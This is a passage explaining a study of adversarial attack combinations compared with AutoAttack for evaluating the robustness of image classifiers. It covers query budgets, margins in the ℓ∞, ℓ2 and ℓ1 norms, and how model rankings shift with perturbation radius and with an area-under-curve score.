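| Norm | First untargeted runs | Random restarts | Targeted runs | Part of the total spent on APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 | 7,500 |
| ℓ2 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 | 2,900 |
| ℓ1 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 | 9,000 |

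The ℓ∞ row is surprising, because nine targeted runs of ordinary APGD had clearly beaten five restarts on nearly every CIFAR and ImageNet model. The greedy rule may be part of the reason. It cannot give a lower-ranked target more queries than a higher-ranked one, so it must allocate queries to the top target first. But an untargeted run already tends to push toward that class, so those queries add little and the algorithm may never reach the targets that would help. Scionis and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it can't fully explain the result, because the same rule did choose many targeted runs in ℓ2.

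### Small margins in ℓ∞

The next table compares the 12,000-query combinations with AutoAttack on the 13 unseen models. The last two columns use the usual radius for each norm and dataset.

| Norm | Average optimality, AutoAttack | Average optimality, new combination | Matched or beat AutoAttack on the curve | Matched or beat it at the usual radius | Average change in robust accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
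| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |

In ℓ∞, the difference in optimality ranged from 0.18 points in AutoAttack's favor to 0.95 in favor of the new combination, with a median of 0.23. These margins are small enough for the method of comparison to matter. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten radii per model and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve bends upward, the line lies above it and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

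At the usual ℓ∞ radius, AutoAttack was the better test. The new combination beat it on one model, by two images out of 1,000, tied on four and lost on eight by 0.1 to 0.9 points. AutoAttack also needed fewer queries, averaging at most 6,691 per image on any of these models. The new combination is better when an evaluator wants results at every radius, because its 12,000 queries cover them all.

The largest ℓ2 gains over AutoAttack came on ImageNet models trained for ℓ∞. On one of them, robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3 fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. On the study's four CIFAR-10 models trained specifically for ℓ2, all in the group used for learning the division, the two methods agreed to within 0.1 points. AutoAttack's ℓ2 scores are therefore probably reliable for the models that people usually enter in an ℓ2 ranking, and less reliable for models trained for another norm.

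The new combinations do not yet meet RobustBench's condition for replacing AutoAttack. They are not consistently stronger at the usual ℓ∞ radius, and every attack in them needs gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations therefore can't faithfully evaluate models with masked gradients. Adding Square Attack, which needs no gradients, would be an obvious improvement.

### How rankings change with the radius

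Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models by AutoAttack's results at each of the ten radii. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models changed rank by at least five places across the radii. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models changed by at least two.

The ranking inevitably changes somewhat with the perturbation radius. At a radius near zero, models rank by clean accuracy. At a very large radius, every model's robust accuracy is close to zero, so the order depends on a few images. The ℓ2 ranking also includes models trained for different norms.

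To avoid choosing a radius, they propose ranking models by the area under the curve. For each image, they take the largest change that any of the compared models can withstand, according to the new attacks. These values give the curve of an imaginary best model, and each real model's score is its own area as a percentage of that curve's area. The table shows the six highest-scoring ImageNet models in ℓ∞:

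| Model | Robust accuracy at 4/255 (AutoAttack) | Area score |
|---|---|---|
| Singh, first model | 53.8% | 83.9% |
| Singh, second model | 53.0% | 82.0% |
| Singh, third model | 51.3% | 79.5% |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz | 53.9% | 75.0% |
| Chen | 45.2% | 74.1% |
| Debenedetti | 46.0% | 65.9% |

Rodríguez-Muñoz's model ranks first by a single image at the usual radius, but fourth by area under the curve. It leads Chen's model by 8.7 points at 4/255, but the two curves cross at a larger radius and the areas under them are almost equal, which a leaderboard with only one radius cannot show.

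On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, the setting for most published defenses, the choice matters much less. The area score moves one of Gowal and colleagues' models from third place to first and swaps the next pair of models, but otherwise the order is nearly the same as at 8/255.

The area score gives weight to every radius up to the point where the imaginary best model fails on its last image, which may include radii so large that the label no longer fits the image. It also depends on which models are in the comparison, so adding a stronger one lowers the scores of the others. The curve is more useful than either summary because readers can look at the radii that matter for their application.

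Changing the norm affects the ranking far more than changing the radius does. A model by Gowal and colleagues ranked first by area in ℓ∞ but 16th of 20 in ℓ2 and 14th in ℓ1. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 66.5% at the usual ℓ∞ radius and 9.1% at the usual ℓ1 radius. A model trained for ℓ1 ranked first in ℓ1, third in ℓ2 and 16th in ℓ∞.

Curves can also save time when comparing a new defense with an established one. The evaluator first attacks the new model with the 4,000-query combination. If its curve lies below the established model's 12,000-query curve, the evaluator can stop after a third of the queries, because more queries can only lower the new model's curve and it cannot rank higher under this test. The established model's curve is only an upper bound, though, so a stronger attack might still reverse the order.
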